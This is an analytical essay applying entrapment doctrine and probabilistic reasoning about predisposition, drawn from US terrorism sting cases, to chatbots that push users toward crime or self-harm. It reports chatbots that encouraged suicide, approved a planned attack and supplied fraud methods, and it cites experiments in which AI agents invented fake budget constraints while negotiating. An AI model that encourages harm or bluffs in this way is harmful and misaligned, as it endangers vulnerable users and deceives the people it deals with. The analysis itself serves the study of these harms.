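James Cromitie talked about violence far more readily than Poehlman did. He was 42, worked nights at a Walmart for less than $14,000 a year, and had several convictions for petty drug offences. In June 2008 he approached Shahed Hussain, a paid FBI informer posing as a wealthy Pakistani businessman, in the car park of a mosque in Newburgh, New York. According to Hussain, Cromitie said in this first conversation that he wanted to die like a martyr and to "do something to America". Eleven months later, Cromitie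 planted fake bombs outside two synagogues in the Bronx while three other men kept watch. The group also planned to fire missiles at military aircraft. The FBI had supplied the bombs and missiles, none of which worked.

A jury rejected the men's entrapment defence after eight days of deliberation. In the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Cromitie (Williams)* (2013), all three judges accepted that the government had induced Cromitie, so his appeal depended on predisposition. That court recognises three ways to prove it: similar past crimes, a ready response to the inducement, or an "already formed design" to commit the crime. The judges agreed that Cromitie had no similar past crimes and had not responded readily, so only an already formed design could prove predisposition.

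The majority held that a design for terrorism can be "a rather generalized idea or intent to inflict harm" on American interests. It reasoned that al-Qaeda's recruits seldom have a target in mind when the recruiter finds them. Chief Judge Jacobs dissented, arguing that a generalised idea is by definition unformed, and that entrapment turns such an idea into an act when it would otherwise have remained an idea. Each side interpreted Cromitie's words in line with its own view.

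| What Cromitie said | Second Circuit majority | Jacobs |
|---|---|---|
| He wanted to die like a martyr and "do something to America" (June 2008) | He was willing to attack, as his later remarks confirmed | Wishes and boastful piety |
| He had wanted to do something in the US "since I was 7" (November 2008) | The desire was old | He had put the idea off permanently |
| "I'd like to get a synagogue" (November 2008) | He volunteered this while watching television news | Hussain had been pressing him for targets in the same conversation |
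| He would tell Allah that "I did that on my own" (February 2009) | He admitted that Hussain had not caused his plans | He said it months into the inducement, while Hussain was pushing him to scout targets |

Jacobs added a footnote to the second remark: "When I was seven, I wanted to be a fireman."

Hussain did not record his first meeting with Cromitie, so the only evidence of what Cromitie said there was Hussain's testimony. Hussain was a poor witness. He had a fraud conviction, and he told the jury that the $250,000 he mentioned to Cromitie on tape was a code word for the cost of the operation, which the court found no reasonable juror could believe. The majority nevertheless thought the later tapes gave the jury ample grounds to trust his account of the first meeting. The jury could therefore use what Cromitie said during months of persuasion to support the only evidence from before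 the persuasion began.

Cromitie's behaviour when Hussain was not with him did not fit his talk well. Hussain spent more than eight weeks in Pakistan that winter, and on his return Cromitie told him, "I just dropped everything." Soon afterwards Cromitie said he was leaving for North Carolina. He apparently did not go, but he had no contact with Hussain for six weeks, although Hussain kept trying to phone him. A neighbour testified that Cromitie had sold him the camera Hussain had bought to photograph targets. In April Cromitie rang Hussain to say he needed money. Hussain replied that he could make him $250,000, and Cromitie asked to meet.

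The trial judge, Colleen McMahon, was convinced that nothing like the attack would have happened if the government had just kept an eye on Cromitie, but she still upheld the jury's finding that he was predisposed. The majority saw no contradiction, because a man who would never organise a bombing might join one if a real terrorist recruiter approached him. Jacobs considered what Cromitie would have done if everyone had left him alone, and thought he would have gone on stewing in his rage indefinitely. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what to compare the sting with. If the majority's comparison is the right one, it matters how likely a real recruiter was to approach Cromitie, and none of his many statements that the majority listed is evidence about that.

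### Inferring the disposition from the act

Predisposition was harder to prove for the other three defendants, although the judges unanimously rejected their appeals. David Williams was the first to join Cromitie, and the two men brought in the others within days. Prosecutors had no evidence that any of the three had considered terrorism before, and no direct evidence of when or how anyone had asked them to join. They relied on how quickly the men became involved. Hodgen, in *Resuscitating the Entrapment Defense* (2021), quotes McMahon's remark that this speed was "literally the only thing that could support a finding of predisposition".

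Hodgen objects that juries can infer predisposition from a defendant's part in the very crime that the government created. The inference is circular if the act is the only evidence, because every defendant who pleads entrapment has gone along with the plan. If going along proved predisposition, nobody could ever be entrapped. Jacobs made the same objection to his colleagues' use of Cromitie's later statements: "otherwise the induced act would always evidence the predisposition to do it". But he accepted the other three defendants' quick agreement as evidence of predisposition, reasoning that someone who agrees at once has no qualms to overcome.

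In a footnote, the majority admitted that it found this troublesome. A person who had never thought of the crime until that minute can agree as promptly as one who has waited years for the opportunity. The judges suggested that courts perhaps rely on jurors to convict the people who would probably have agreed if someone other than a government agent had asked.

Accepting an agent's offer is some evidence of predisposition, but how much depends on how many people who were not predisposed would also have accepted. Suppose agents approach 1,000 people, of whom 10 are predisposed, and 9 of those 10 accept however they are approached. If the agents use strong pressure and 5% of the other 990 give in, they catch 9 predisposed people and about 50 others, so only about 15% of those caught were predisposed. If the agents make an offer without pressure and only 0.2% of the others accept, they catch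 the same 9 people and about 2 others, so about 82% of those caught were predisposed.

In general, if *p* is the share of targets who are predisposed, *a* the share of these who accept, and *b* the share of everyone else who accept, then the predisposed share of those caught is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The pressure mainly raises *b*. A predisposed person is 450 times as likely as anyone else to accept the bare offer, but only 18 times as likely to accept under strong pressure. Acceptance is therefore strong evidence only when the inducement is weak. Under strong pressure, it raises the chance that a target was predisposed from 1% to 15%, which is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even with the bare offer, the chance is 82%, so about two of every eleven people convicted on that evidence would be wrongly convicted.

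The numbers are invented, but changing them shows that the choice of targets also matters. If the agents had good grounds for choosing their targets, so that 300 of the 1,000 were predisposed, the same strong pressure would catch 270 predisposed people and 35 others, and 89% of those caught would have been predisposed. Most of the support for predisposition would then come from the evidence that led the agents to these targets. The Canadian rule that police need reasonable suspicion or a genuine inquiry before offering someone a chance to commit a crime can therefore make a sting's results better evidence of predisposition, as well as protect people from random temptation.

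Even someone who agrees to a bombing may not have been predisposed to it. Very few ordinary people would agree, so *b* is small, but very few people are predisposed to bomb anyone, so *p* is small too. If one target in 1,000 is predisposed and 0.5% of the rest give in to pressure, the predisposed share of those caught is again about 15%.

### What each sign is worth

Similar past conduct is the best evidence because no agent can have produced it. Jacobs thought it was highly predictive, and that a formed design should count only if it predicted the crime about as well. But the conduct has to be real. Cromitie told Hussain that he had bombed a police station in 1994, and the court still found that he had no history of similar crimes. A clean past means little unless someone has looked properly, as the agents who searched Poehlman's home did.

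Earlier speech also predates the sting, but it predicts much less. Aziz (2023), in *Race, Entrapment, and Manufacturing "Homegrown Terrorism"*, criticises prosecutors for using Muslim defendants' old social media posts to prove predisposition when an informer or undercover agent had developed and led the plot. She objects partly on free speech grounds, but the posts are also weak evidence. Jacobs observed that grievances and impulses to lash out are common and in most people never lead to anything. If thousands of people post similar things and almost none attack anyone, a post raises the probability of an attack only slightly.

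Who first raised the crime is a limited guide to predisposition, because different people can supply different parts of a plan. Cromitie spoke first of harming America, while Hussain proposed the specific attacks and provided the weapons. Poehlman put into explicit words what the government had only hinted at. A judge who asks only who mentioned the crime first can reach either answer by choosing how precisely to define the crime. The person's replies while the idea was still vague are more informative. In his first replies to Sharon's hint, Poehlman offered to be an ordinary father.

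Courts give reluctance the most weight among the factors they list, but a person may hesitate because they object to the crime or because they fear arrest. Kozinski acknowledged that Poehlman might have been holding back as a drug dealer does with a buyer who could be a police officer, but concluded that the early messages still gave the government no evidence of predisposition. What a person says while hesitating can help show the reason. When Hussain pressed Cromitie for a decision in April 2009, Cromitie said he did not care about killing a synagogue full of men and was worried about his own safety. That remark suggests fear of the consequences more than conscience, although he made it two days after the talk of $250,000.

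That sum was about eighteen years of Cromitie's wages. Accepting a large reward is weaker evidence of predisposition, because more people with no prior interest would take it. A large offer may also mean that smaller ones had failed. Kozinski reasoned that a predisposed person needs little persuading, so the harder the government has to work, the less likely the person was predisposed. McAdams notes that inducement and predisposition often merge in practice for this reason. The inference can fail, because an agent may press harder than necessary out of impatience. The FBI told Hussain to "go a little bit harder" on Cromitie to see how he would respond.

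The strength of a reward also depends on what the person lacks. Sharon offered Poehlman acceptance rather than money, and she used the name he took when dressed as a woman. Other women online had rebuked him, and one had suggested that he kill himself. A reader who didn't know this history might see the emails as an invitation with no reward attached.

Quick agreement is stronger evidence of predisposition when the offer is ordinary. The three men who joined Cromitie agreed within days, but for $5,000 each, so their readiness was weaker evidence than if they had agreed without pay.

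The most useful evidence from after the first contact is what a person does on their own initiative. Prosecutors can use later conduct to prove predisposition only if it is independent of the government's attention, and a step nobody asked for comes closest to that. David Williams told Cromitie that he wanted to be armed, and bought a semi-automatic pistol. The purchase is better evidence of commitment than anything he said to please Hussain, but it doesn't show when the commitment began, since someone who was talked into a crime may still prepare for it energetically. Inaction is easier to interpret, as when Cromitie spent eight weeks without Hussain and did none of what he knew he was supposed to do.

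### What the studies of terrorism stings found

Single cases cannot show whether stings like Cromitie's are typical. For *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (2015), Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk built a database of 580 American terrorism prosecutions since September 2001 and checked the 317 that involved an informer for twenty indicators of possible entrapment. The indicators were widespread, and there were significantly more of them in the most serious cases, which involved a specific plot to attack. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk estimated that only about 9% of all jihadi prosecutions, and 5% of those with informers, had probably stopped a genuine threat.

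The coding covered allegations as well as established facts, and a count of indicators does not show what any defendant would otherwise have done. The plot cases could have more indicators because informers manufactured the plots, or because an informer who spends a year on a plot has more occasions to do something that counts as an indicator. At the other extreme, according to Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, defenders of the government come close to treating entrapment in a terrorism case as impossible by definition.

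Other counts support this. BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis* reports that the journalist Trevor Aaronson examined 158 defendants charged after FBI stings and found 49 in plots that an agent provocateur had instigated. Aziz collected 646 federal terrorism-related cases against Muslims from 2001 to 2021, at least 290 of which involved stings. Human Rights Watch's *Illusion of Justice* (2014), quoted in Norris (2019), went further, concluding that FBI operations had "created terrorists out of law-abiding individuals", in some cases by inventing the target's willingness to act. That conclusion concerns the targets' earlier state of mind as well as the FBI's conduct, so it needs evidence from before the first contact, which was very thin in Cromitie's case. Aziz says her article does not address whether the men would have turned to terrorism if left alone.

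All these databases contain only people whom the government prosecuted, so they omit targets who turned the informer away. Without those refusals, nobody can calculate what share of targets gave in or compare the acceptance rates of strong and weak approaches, so the calculation above used invented numbers for these rates.

### How often the defence succeeds

Aziz found that defendants had raised entrapment before or during trial in only 36 of her cases, and that it had failed every time. But several of these defendants pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether the government had entrapped them. In *How Entrapment Still Matters*, Norris (2020) disputes the common claim that the defence has never succeeded in a terrorism case. He found that entrapment claims had contributed to full or partial acquittals, hung juries and unexpectedly lenient sentences. In some cases prosecutors dropped charges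 and freed convicted defendants rather than risk a successful entrapment defence at a retrial. A count of outright defence wins would miss most of these results.

Nobody has a reliable success rate for the entrapment defence in crime generally. Hodgen explains that prosecutors usually cannot appeal an acquittal and that courts rarely publish trial-level decisions, so the published cases are mostly ones in which the defence failed. Lawyers and commentators nevertheless agree that it rarely works, and Hodgen found no sign that it succeeds more often in states that use the objective test.

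A low success rate does not show that most defendants were predisposed. Many people with a plausible claim never raise it at trial, because they would have to admit the act, risk a longer sentence and let the jury hear about their past crimes. Prosecutors may also decline to charge the clearest cases of entrapment. Hodgen accepts that this may happen but doubts that it explains everything, since cases like Cromitie's did go to trial. He suspects that jurors have little sympathy for people who agreed to bombings or sex crimes, whoever had the idea. General verdicts can't confirm his suspicion, because jurors don't explain them. After Poehlman's trial, the appeal judges could not tell whether the jurors had found no inducement or had found him predisposed, and Kozinski urged trial courts to have juries answer the two questions separately.

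## Applying the entrapment tests to a chatbot conversation

Suppose Paul, who burned his partner's van after talking to a chatbot for an hour, pleads entrapment at his trial. The plea will almost certainly fail, because the defence stops the state from punishing people for crimes its own agents brought about, and no police officer or informer spoke to Paul. The company that runs the chatbot cannot prosecute him and gains nothing from his conviction. If a friend had talked him into burning the van, he would generally have no defence either.

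The chatbot also lacks the aims that turn persuasion into entrapment. In *The Concept of Entrapment*, Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2017) define entrapment by five conditions. An agent plans that a target will commit an act; the act is criminal, immoral or embarrassing; the agent procures it by solicitation, persuasion or incitement; the agent intends it to be traceable to the target; and the agent intends that someone will be able to prosecute or expose the target for it. The philosophers discuss a mafioso who takes a hanger-on to a kneecapping, supposedly as lookout, and manipulates him into doing it himself, to tie him more closely to the gang. They call this "mere beguilement" because the mafioso doesn't want to expose the man, although they think it raises similar ethical questions. A chatbot that talks a user into a crime does at most what the mafioso did, and it may have no plan.

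### Why private persuasion is no excuse

It is hard to explain why only the government's targets get an entrapment defence. In *The Government Beguiled Me*, Yaffe (2005) imagines two people who have never considered stealing. Someone offers each the security codes to a building full of valuables, and each gives in. One tempter is a private criminal and the other a government agent, but both thieves believe they are dealing with a private criminal. Only the agent's target can plead entrapment, although both thieves did the same thing in the same state of mind.

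Yaffe argues that official misconduct, which a private criminal cannot commit, doesn't fully explain why the defence covers only people tempted by the government, because that leaves open why the conduct is wrong. Under the Model Penal Code, persuasion is improper if it risks drawing in people who were not ready to offend. But creating a risk is bad only if the outcome would be bad, so the Code's supporters must explain what is wrong with catching an unready person. If they answer that such a person isn't culpable, then the private criminal's target isn't culpable either and should also go free. The agent's insistence doesn't explain the difference either, because pressure that amounts to duress excuses people no matter who applies it. Yaffe concludes that people who were not predisposed and gave in to the government fail to meet a condition for deserving legal punishment, while those who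 gave in to a private tempter meet it.

The law professor Anthony Dillof bases the defence on fairness instead. One such argument starts from the fact that many people would give in to some temptation they will never meet. If the state picks one of them, supplies the temptation and then punishes him, he suffers because he was picked, not because he is worse than the others. This argument does not help Paul much, since nobody picked him to punish him. He was unlucky to meet such persuasion, but so is anyone who has a persuasive criminal as a friend.

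Some private groups do set traps, such as the self-styled "paedophile hunters" who pose online as children and report or publicly expose the adults who approach them. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi note in *Entrapment and 'Paedophile Hunters'* that courts almost always treat entrapment by such groups differently from entrapment by the police. They find this hard to justify in countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, because the right to a fair trial depends on how evidence was gathered, not on who gathered it. Even if courts accepted this argument, Paul could hardly use it. His chat log may end up as evidence, but nobody persuaded him to burn the van in order to gather evidence against him.

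The remedies Hill and colleagues list are more relevant to chatbots, because they include prosecuting the hunters and awarding damages to the person they entrapped. A court can hold a private inducer liable without acquitting the person induced. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains that under English law, someone who encourages a crime can be guilty of it as if they had committed it, whether or not the person who carried it out is convicted. So Paul may be fully responsible for the fire even if the company is also liable for its chatbot's part in it.

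Hill and colleagues separate the question of whether entrapment occurred from the questions of whether the tempter did wrong and whether the person tempted is to blame. In chatbot cases, the entrapment tests cannot determine whether the user is guilty, but they can organise the evidence about what the AI did to the user and what its developer should be held responsible for.

### Was this user ready?

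The legal scholar Andrew Carlon, whom Hill and colleagues quote, observes that both tests start from a finding that the police induced the crime and then change one thing. The subjective test removes the encouragement but keeps the defendant, while the objective test keeps the encouragement but replaces the defendant with someone who was not predisposed. For Paul, the subjective test compares what he did with what he would have done without the chatbot, and the objective test compares him with other users who receive the same messages. Someone investigating the fire needs to know about Paul himself, while an evaluator can study the effect on other users before anyone gets hurt.

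Under the subjective test, the investigator would have to establish whether Paul was ready to burn the van before the chatbot first influenced him. On Yaffe's version of the test, the defence succeeds if, without the government's actions, the defendant would not have committed the same type of crime on some other "relevant" occasion. An occasion is usually relevant if it might have come up in the ordinary course of things. An unlikely occasion can also be relevant if the person was looking for it, and a likely one can be irrelevant if the person was trying to avoid it.

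These rules fit chatbot users quite well. Someone who spent the previous week searching online for the yard's opening hours was looking for an opportunity to act. But if someone trying to avoid such an opportunity asks a chatbot for help not to hurt himself, and the chatbot encourages him to do it, it is a poor answer to say that he might well have relapsed on another night.

Yaffe also distinguishes a predisposition from a disposition in the broad sense. Everyone who gives in to a temptation had some trait that made them give in. So when a company says a user "must already have been vulnerable", its claim is true of every user who gives in, including those who would never have acted without the chatbot. To show predisposition, the company would need evidence that the user would have acted, or tried to act, on some other relevant occasion.

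In Yaffe's view, evidence of predisposition is relevant only if it reveals something about the deliberation that led to the act. A user who attempted suicide ten years ago and then recovered may be at higher risk than other people, but the attempt doesn't show that he was considering suicide when he opened the app. The U.S. Supreme Court treated Joseph Sherman's old drug convictions in much the same way.

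It can be hard to tell when an AI's influence began. A man might talk to a companion app every day for a year and first mention violence in the eleventh month. A test that starts from that message would make him look predisposed, because he raised the subject. But ten months of conversation may have cut him off from his friends and fed his grievance, the kind of gradual influence Krook warns about. The *Jacobson* majority would measure from the first contact, while Justice O'Connor's dissent would measure from the first suggestion of the crime. The earlier date is safer in chatbot cases, because it doesn't assume that the months of talk were harmless. An investigator would still need evidence that the conversations changed him, since people also become isolated and resentful without any app.

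### An ordinary user or a vulnerable one?

The objective test uses a hypothetical person, who in police stings is a normally law-abiding citizen. Hill and colleagues specify someone of about average virtue, and they adapt the test to private cases by replacing the law-abiding person with an ethically upstanding one. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be an ordinary user. But the reported deaths and attacks often involve people in a mental health crisis. Evaluators and courts must therefore decide whether to judge a chatbot's messages by their likely effect on an ordinary user or on a vulnerable user the developer could have foreseen.

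There are good reasons to use the ordinary user as the standard. Nearly any remark could push somebody towards harm, so a developer that had to make every message safe for the most fragile reader would end up with a chatbot that refused to discuss grief, write crime fiction or let an angry person complain about his boss. The chatbot would be less useful to most people, and some distressed users could no longer talk to it about their troubles. The developer would also have to look for signs of mental illness in everyone's conversations, which many people would find intrusive. It also seems unfair to blame a developer for a reply that would be harmless to almost anyone when the user gave no sign of being more vulnerable than most.

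The case for building the test around a vulnerable user rests largely on scale. A police officer approaches a few people, but hundreds of millions use the largest chatbots, so developers can be certain that some of their users are suicidal, delusional or close to violence. At that scale, a test built around the ordinary user can miss serious harm. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of people who commit some violent act from 1 to 10 in every 99,000 who were not disposed to it. The chance that any one of them will offend is still only about 1 in 10,000, which hardly looks like the "substantial risk" in the Model Penal Code. But among 100 million such users, the increase would mean about 9,000 more violent acts.

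Vulnerable people may also rely on chatbots more than others do. Krook argues that people who are emotionally dependent on someone are easier to manipulate, and that lonely people may turn to therapy chatbots as their only source of advice. He cites a chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to a user with an eating disorder. That advice might be harmless or even helpful to most people, so it would pass a test based on the ordinary user.

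The best test probably starts with an ordinary user and adds whatever the chatbot's developer knew or should have known about the actual one. If a user has written that he hasn't slept for three days and hears voices, the test should consider how the reply would affect someone in that state. If a company sells its chatbot as a therapist, it should expect troubled users from the first message. The Californian and Canadian courts already make similar adjustments in sting cases. Without the words "should have known", a company could escape responsibility by building a system that never detects distress. The standard still won't protect people who hide their condition completely.

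An evaluator also has to judge more than the last message. A stranger who read only "you know what you have to do" would probably ignore it. An ordinary person might react differently if it came from a companion chatbot that had been their main confidant for six months, so an evaluator who tests the sentence by itself will underestimate its effect.

### Users who were willing but did not know how

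Another hard case is a user who would like to commit a crime but has no idea how. Owen resents his rich uncle and would happily take his savings, but he doesn't know how to steal from a bank account. Half daydreaming, he asks a chatbot how fraudsters do it. The chatbot explains the method in detail, adapts it to the uncle's bank and drafts the messages. A week later, Owen empties the account.

Hill and colleagues would probably call the chatbot's help enabling. They say that an agent who gives someone a weapon or counterfeiting equipment, but does not solicit, persuade or incite them to use it, has not procured the crime. Judge Posner's reasoning in *Hollingsworth* supports the opposite conclusion. Owen resembles Posner's willing but untrained counterfeiter, since no real fraudster was likely to recruit him. On that view, he was not predisposed, and the chatbot's help could count as creating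 the crime.

A chatbot makes this problem harder because it provides the means in words. Unlike a printing press, an explanation of how to commit a fraud can also show the reader that it would be easy. Owen's daydream may have become an intention only when he learned that the plan could work. Hill and colleagues define procurement as influencing someone's will through the content of what one communicates. Instructions have content too, but Hill and colleagues also require an active suggestion. In their example, leaving a wallet on the pavement offers an opportunity, while adding "You could steal that!" encourages the theft. If the chatbot had told Owen that he could easily commit the fraud himself, it would have encouraged him in the same way.

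Yaffe's requirement is stricter. He counts something as a temptation only if the tempter presents the act under the description that the law bans, so a tempter would have to propose stealing as stealing. This is too narrow for chatbots, which can make a harmful act attractive without naming it. Krook mentions a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself and meet it in heaven. An invitation to meet in heaven does not mention suicide, but in some conversations the user will understand that it means suicide. Judge Kozinski similarly asked what Sharon's hints to Poehlman meant in context.

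It helps to record willingness and ability separately. If Owen was set on stealing and lacked only the method, the chatbot enabled the theft, even if he could never have managed it alone. If its messages also turned an idle wish into a decision, the chatbot contributed to the intention, and if the messages had created a real risk of that change, it induced the theft. Treating both cases as inducement would make all decisive information count as inducement, including telling a determined arsonist about the night watchman when he asks.

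### How likely is it that the AI made the difference?

Once a harm has followed a conversation, the *probability of necessity* is the probability that the harm would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the AI, so an estimate has to come from comparing groups. Everyone who talks to the chatbot falls into one of four groups:

- *A*: people who will do the harm with or without the AI
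- *B*: people who will do it only with the AI
- *C*: people who would do it only without the AI, because the AI protects them
- *D*: people who will not do it in either case

With the AI, the people who do the harm are *A* + *B*. Without it, they would be *A* + *C*. The probability of necessity is the share of the harms with the AI that belong to group *B*, which is *B* / (*A* + *B*). A comparison of the two totals gives only the difference *B* − *C*. If the AI protects nobody, *C* is zero and the difference equals *B*. In that case,

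probability of necessity = (risk with AI − risk without AI) / risk with AI.

The formula also assumes no confounding, meaning that people with and without the AI do not differ in other ways that affect their risk. A randomised experiment would ensure this on average, but nobody can ethically run one in which the outcome is suicide or arson.

The result depends heavily on how many people were already disposed to the harm. In the following invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 users are disposed to it.

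| Users | Number | Harms without AI | Harms with AI | Share of harms due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disposed | 99,000 | 1 | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| Disposed | 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 10/60 = 17% |
| All | 100,000 | 51 | 70 | 19/70 = 27% |

An investigator who knows only that one of the 70 harms followed a conversation should put the chance that the AI made the difference at 27%. That estimate rises to 90% if the investigator learns that the person was not predisposed, and falls to 17% if they were. Evidence about predisposition matters so much because the pooled figure is a poor guide to either kind of case.

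This evidence also has to be very accurate. Suppose an investigator can tell disposed people from others correctly 90% of the time. Of the 60 disposed people who did harm, 6 will wrongly appear undisposed. So will 9 of the 10 who really were undisposed, making 15 in total. The AI made the difference for about 9 of those 15, or 61%, compared with 90% if the investigator made no mistakes. The mistakes matter this much because most of the people who did harm were disposed to it.

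A developer trying to prevent harm would look instead at the 19 harms the AI adds, 10 of which are among disposed users. In any one of the 60 cases of harm among disposed users, the AI probably made no difference, but a developer who ignored these users for that reason would fail to prevent more than half of the added harms.

Confounding can badly distort these figures. Suppose researchers compare the 100,000 users with 100,000 non-users, and only 200 of the non-users are disposed to the harm because distressed people are much more likely to use the chatbot. At the same underlying rates, the non-users would commit about 11 harms instead of 51. The researchers would then attribute 59 of the users' 70 harms to the AI, or 84%, when the true figure is 27%.

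The assumption that the AI protects nobody may also be wrong, since a chatbot could talk some people out of violence. Among the 1,000 disposed users, the increase from 50 harms to 60 could mean that the AI led 10 more people to act and stopped none, or that it stopped 20 people and led 30 others to act. In the second case, 30 of the 60 harms, or 50%, would not have happened without the AI, although the formula still gives 17%. Without confounding, the formula therefore gives a minimum, and the true share may be much higher.

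Even an accurate figure would not distinguish inducement from enablement, because Owen's theft depended on the chatbot whether it changed his mind or only taught him the method.

### Choosing the baseline

The calculation so far compares the chatbot with no AI at all. That baseline is suitable for judging whether a product does more harm than good by existing. But most people who stop using a chatbot will do something else instead, such as search the web, post on a forum, ring a friend or use a different assistant, and each alternative has its own risks.

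The choice of comparison can matter more than any detail of the conversation. Of the 1,000 disposed users in the earlier example, 60 do harm after using the chatbot. Suppose there would have been 50 harms with no AI, 58 if the same users had searched the web, and 30 if they had used a careful assistant that noticed their plans and dissuaded some of them. On the same assumptions as before, the share of the 60 harms due to the chatbot is 17% compared with no AI, 3% compared with a web search, and 50% compared with the careful assistant. All three figures can be correct because each uses a different comparison.

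Web search is the natural baseline when the complaint is that the chatbot gave someone dangerous information. If the first page of results has the same facts, the chatbot added little knowledge, although it may still have encouraged the person. A careful assistant is the better comparison when a developer is choosing between two versions of a model, or when someone claims that a safer design would have prevented a death. American product liability law has a similar standard. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, quote the rule that a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks. The alternative has to be one that someone could have built, because any real chatbot would seem to cause deaths if compared with an imaginary assistant that prevents every suicide.

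An equally bad chatbot is a poor baseline for judging a developer. Hill and colleagues describe a seasoned criminal who is waiting to recruit a target but is scared off when he sees an agent approach the target first. The target would have committed the crime anyway, but Hill and colleagues still count this as entrapment because the agent influenced the target's will. If Owen would have received the same help from a rival company's chatbot, each company could say that its product made no difference, and neither would answer for what it did. A baseline can show whether the harm depended on this chatbot, but someone still has to judge the messages it sent.

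Posner's test has a related weakness because it depends on whether a real criminal would probably have drawn the person in. As more chatbots become able to supply criminal know-how, more willing novices would probably have found help somewhere. They would then count as predisposed even though nothing about them had changed.

Carroll and colleagues proposed a similar baseline for recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles that people see. Their 2022 paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compares the changes a recommender causes in users' preferences with the "natural preference shift", meaning how those preferences would have changed without its influence. They used simulated users to test how a system could be penalised for unwanted shifts. The idea also applies to chatbots because people's intentions change by themselves. An angry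 man may calm down over a weekend or become more dangerous, so his state of mind on Friday is not a sufficient baseline for what he does on Monday. Natural changes can also be harmful. If a suicidal person's intentions develop as they would have without the chatbot, the chatbot has not induced them, but a careful assistant might have saved the person.

Because the results depend so much on the baseline, investigators should choose it before they look at the outcome. A company defending itself will tend to prefer web search as the baseline, and a bereaved family the careful assistant. An investigator with no stake in the case could report the results against both.

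### Whether an AI can intend a harm

Undercover officers know what they are trying to get their targets to do, but it is much less clear that a chatbot intends anything. This matters because the law often requires intent before it blames someone for another person's crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* explains that, under English law, an accessory must have intentionally encouraged or assisted the crime. Two words can be enough encouragement. In an example from one appeal ruling, a man tells another that he intends to kill the other's wife, and the husband encourages him by replying "oh goody". The chatbot that told Jaswant Singh Chail his plan was "very wise" gave at least as much encouragement, and according to the paper, a human who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty. But a chatbot has no legal personality, and the law does not recognise it as having a mind that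 could be guilty. The judge in Chail's case did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable and did not focus on Replika's liability.

Gervais and Nay argue that courts don't need to decide whether an AI has a mind. In their view, legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and courts already infer it from conduct or attribute it to entities without minds. A corporation can be guilty of a crime because of what its employees knew. A man who signs a contract to sell his farm, privately meaning it as a joke, can be bound by it if the buyer reasonably took him seriously. Courts could therefore treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular purposes and hold the people or companies behind it responsible.

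Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the first, they told an agent to build a server program with a login system, and sabotaged its work with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints, although their instructions did not mention bluffing. Gervais and Nay point out that courts treat this kind of persistence and adaptation as evidence of purpose in humans.

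The results bear only indirectly on chatbots that encourage violence or suicide. Gervais and Nay gave their agents explicit goals, but nobody instructs a companion app to cause its user's death. An app can approve of a user's plan because it tends to agree with everything, without directing the conversation towards any outcome. A chatbot would give better evidence of something like purpose if it kept returning to the harmful act after the user changed the subject, or tried new arguments when the old ones failed. The server experiment was also small, and fifty trials without a change of goal are compatible with a true rate of such changes of up to about 6%.

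Gervais and Nay reject convicting an AI, because punishment makes sense only for something that can be blamed. They would look instead at whoever released the system. Under the Model Penal Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they did not foresee the exact harm. A company that knows its chatbot encourages distressed users and releases it anyway could meet that standard. A company that deliberately avoids testing might still be liable, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Gervais and Nay also suggest new offences for creating unjustifiable risks by deploying badly controlled systems, but they want criminal law to remain a backstop to civil liability and regulation.

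The difficulty of establishing an AI's intent therefore affects blame more than it affects how a conversation is classified. An evaluator can estimate the risk that a chatbot's messages create without knowing whether the AI intended anything. The objective test is easier to apply to chatbots for the same reason, since it depends on what the tempter did and how people would respond.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical jobs. In one listing, an agent offered to pay someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could use such a site to offer a large reward for a crime, which would be a familiar form of inducement. It could also divide the crime into innocent-looking errands, so that a courier who delivers a package never learns what is in it. The courier would then have no criminal intention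 for the agent to have induced or enabled, and her liability would probably depend on what she knew. The paper proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for users and hired workers who take risks that are common knowledge. It would also make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks.

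## Experiments on whether chatbots change what people will do

Researchers have randomly assigned people to talk to an AI to test whether it changes their opinions, their willingness to apologise, and whether they sign petitions, give money away or cheat. They study these milder outcomes because they cannot assign people to a chatbot that might talk them into arson.

An AI could raise the number of people who do something by giving them a new intention, by making the act easier, or by lowering an inhibition, for instance by persuading someone who is already tempted that the act is justified. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the number alone, so they have to rely on the details of the experiment.

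### Opinions and moral judgements

One way to look for new views is to have the chatbot argue against what each participant already thinks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 53 young volunteers in Hong Kong. The volunteers read about misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, and rated how immoral it was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and four with one that kept to neutral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above five and for strictness if it was below.

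When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though this analysis covered only 26 people. Ratings after the neutral conversations did not change. Some of the change could be regression to the mean, because the chatbot always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

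Even at face value, the change was modest. People still regarded the acts as clearly immoral after the chatbot had argued for leniency, and their views on punishment did not shift significantly. They were also judging other people's conduct and formed no intention to act themselves, so the experiment shows at most that their moral objection weakened.

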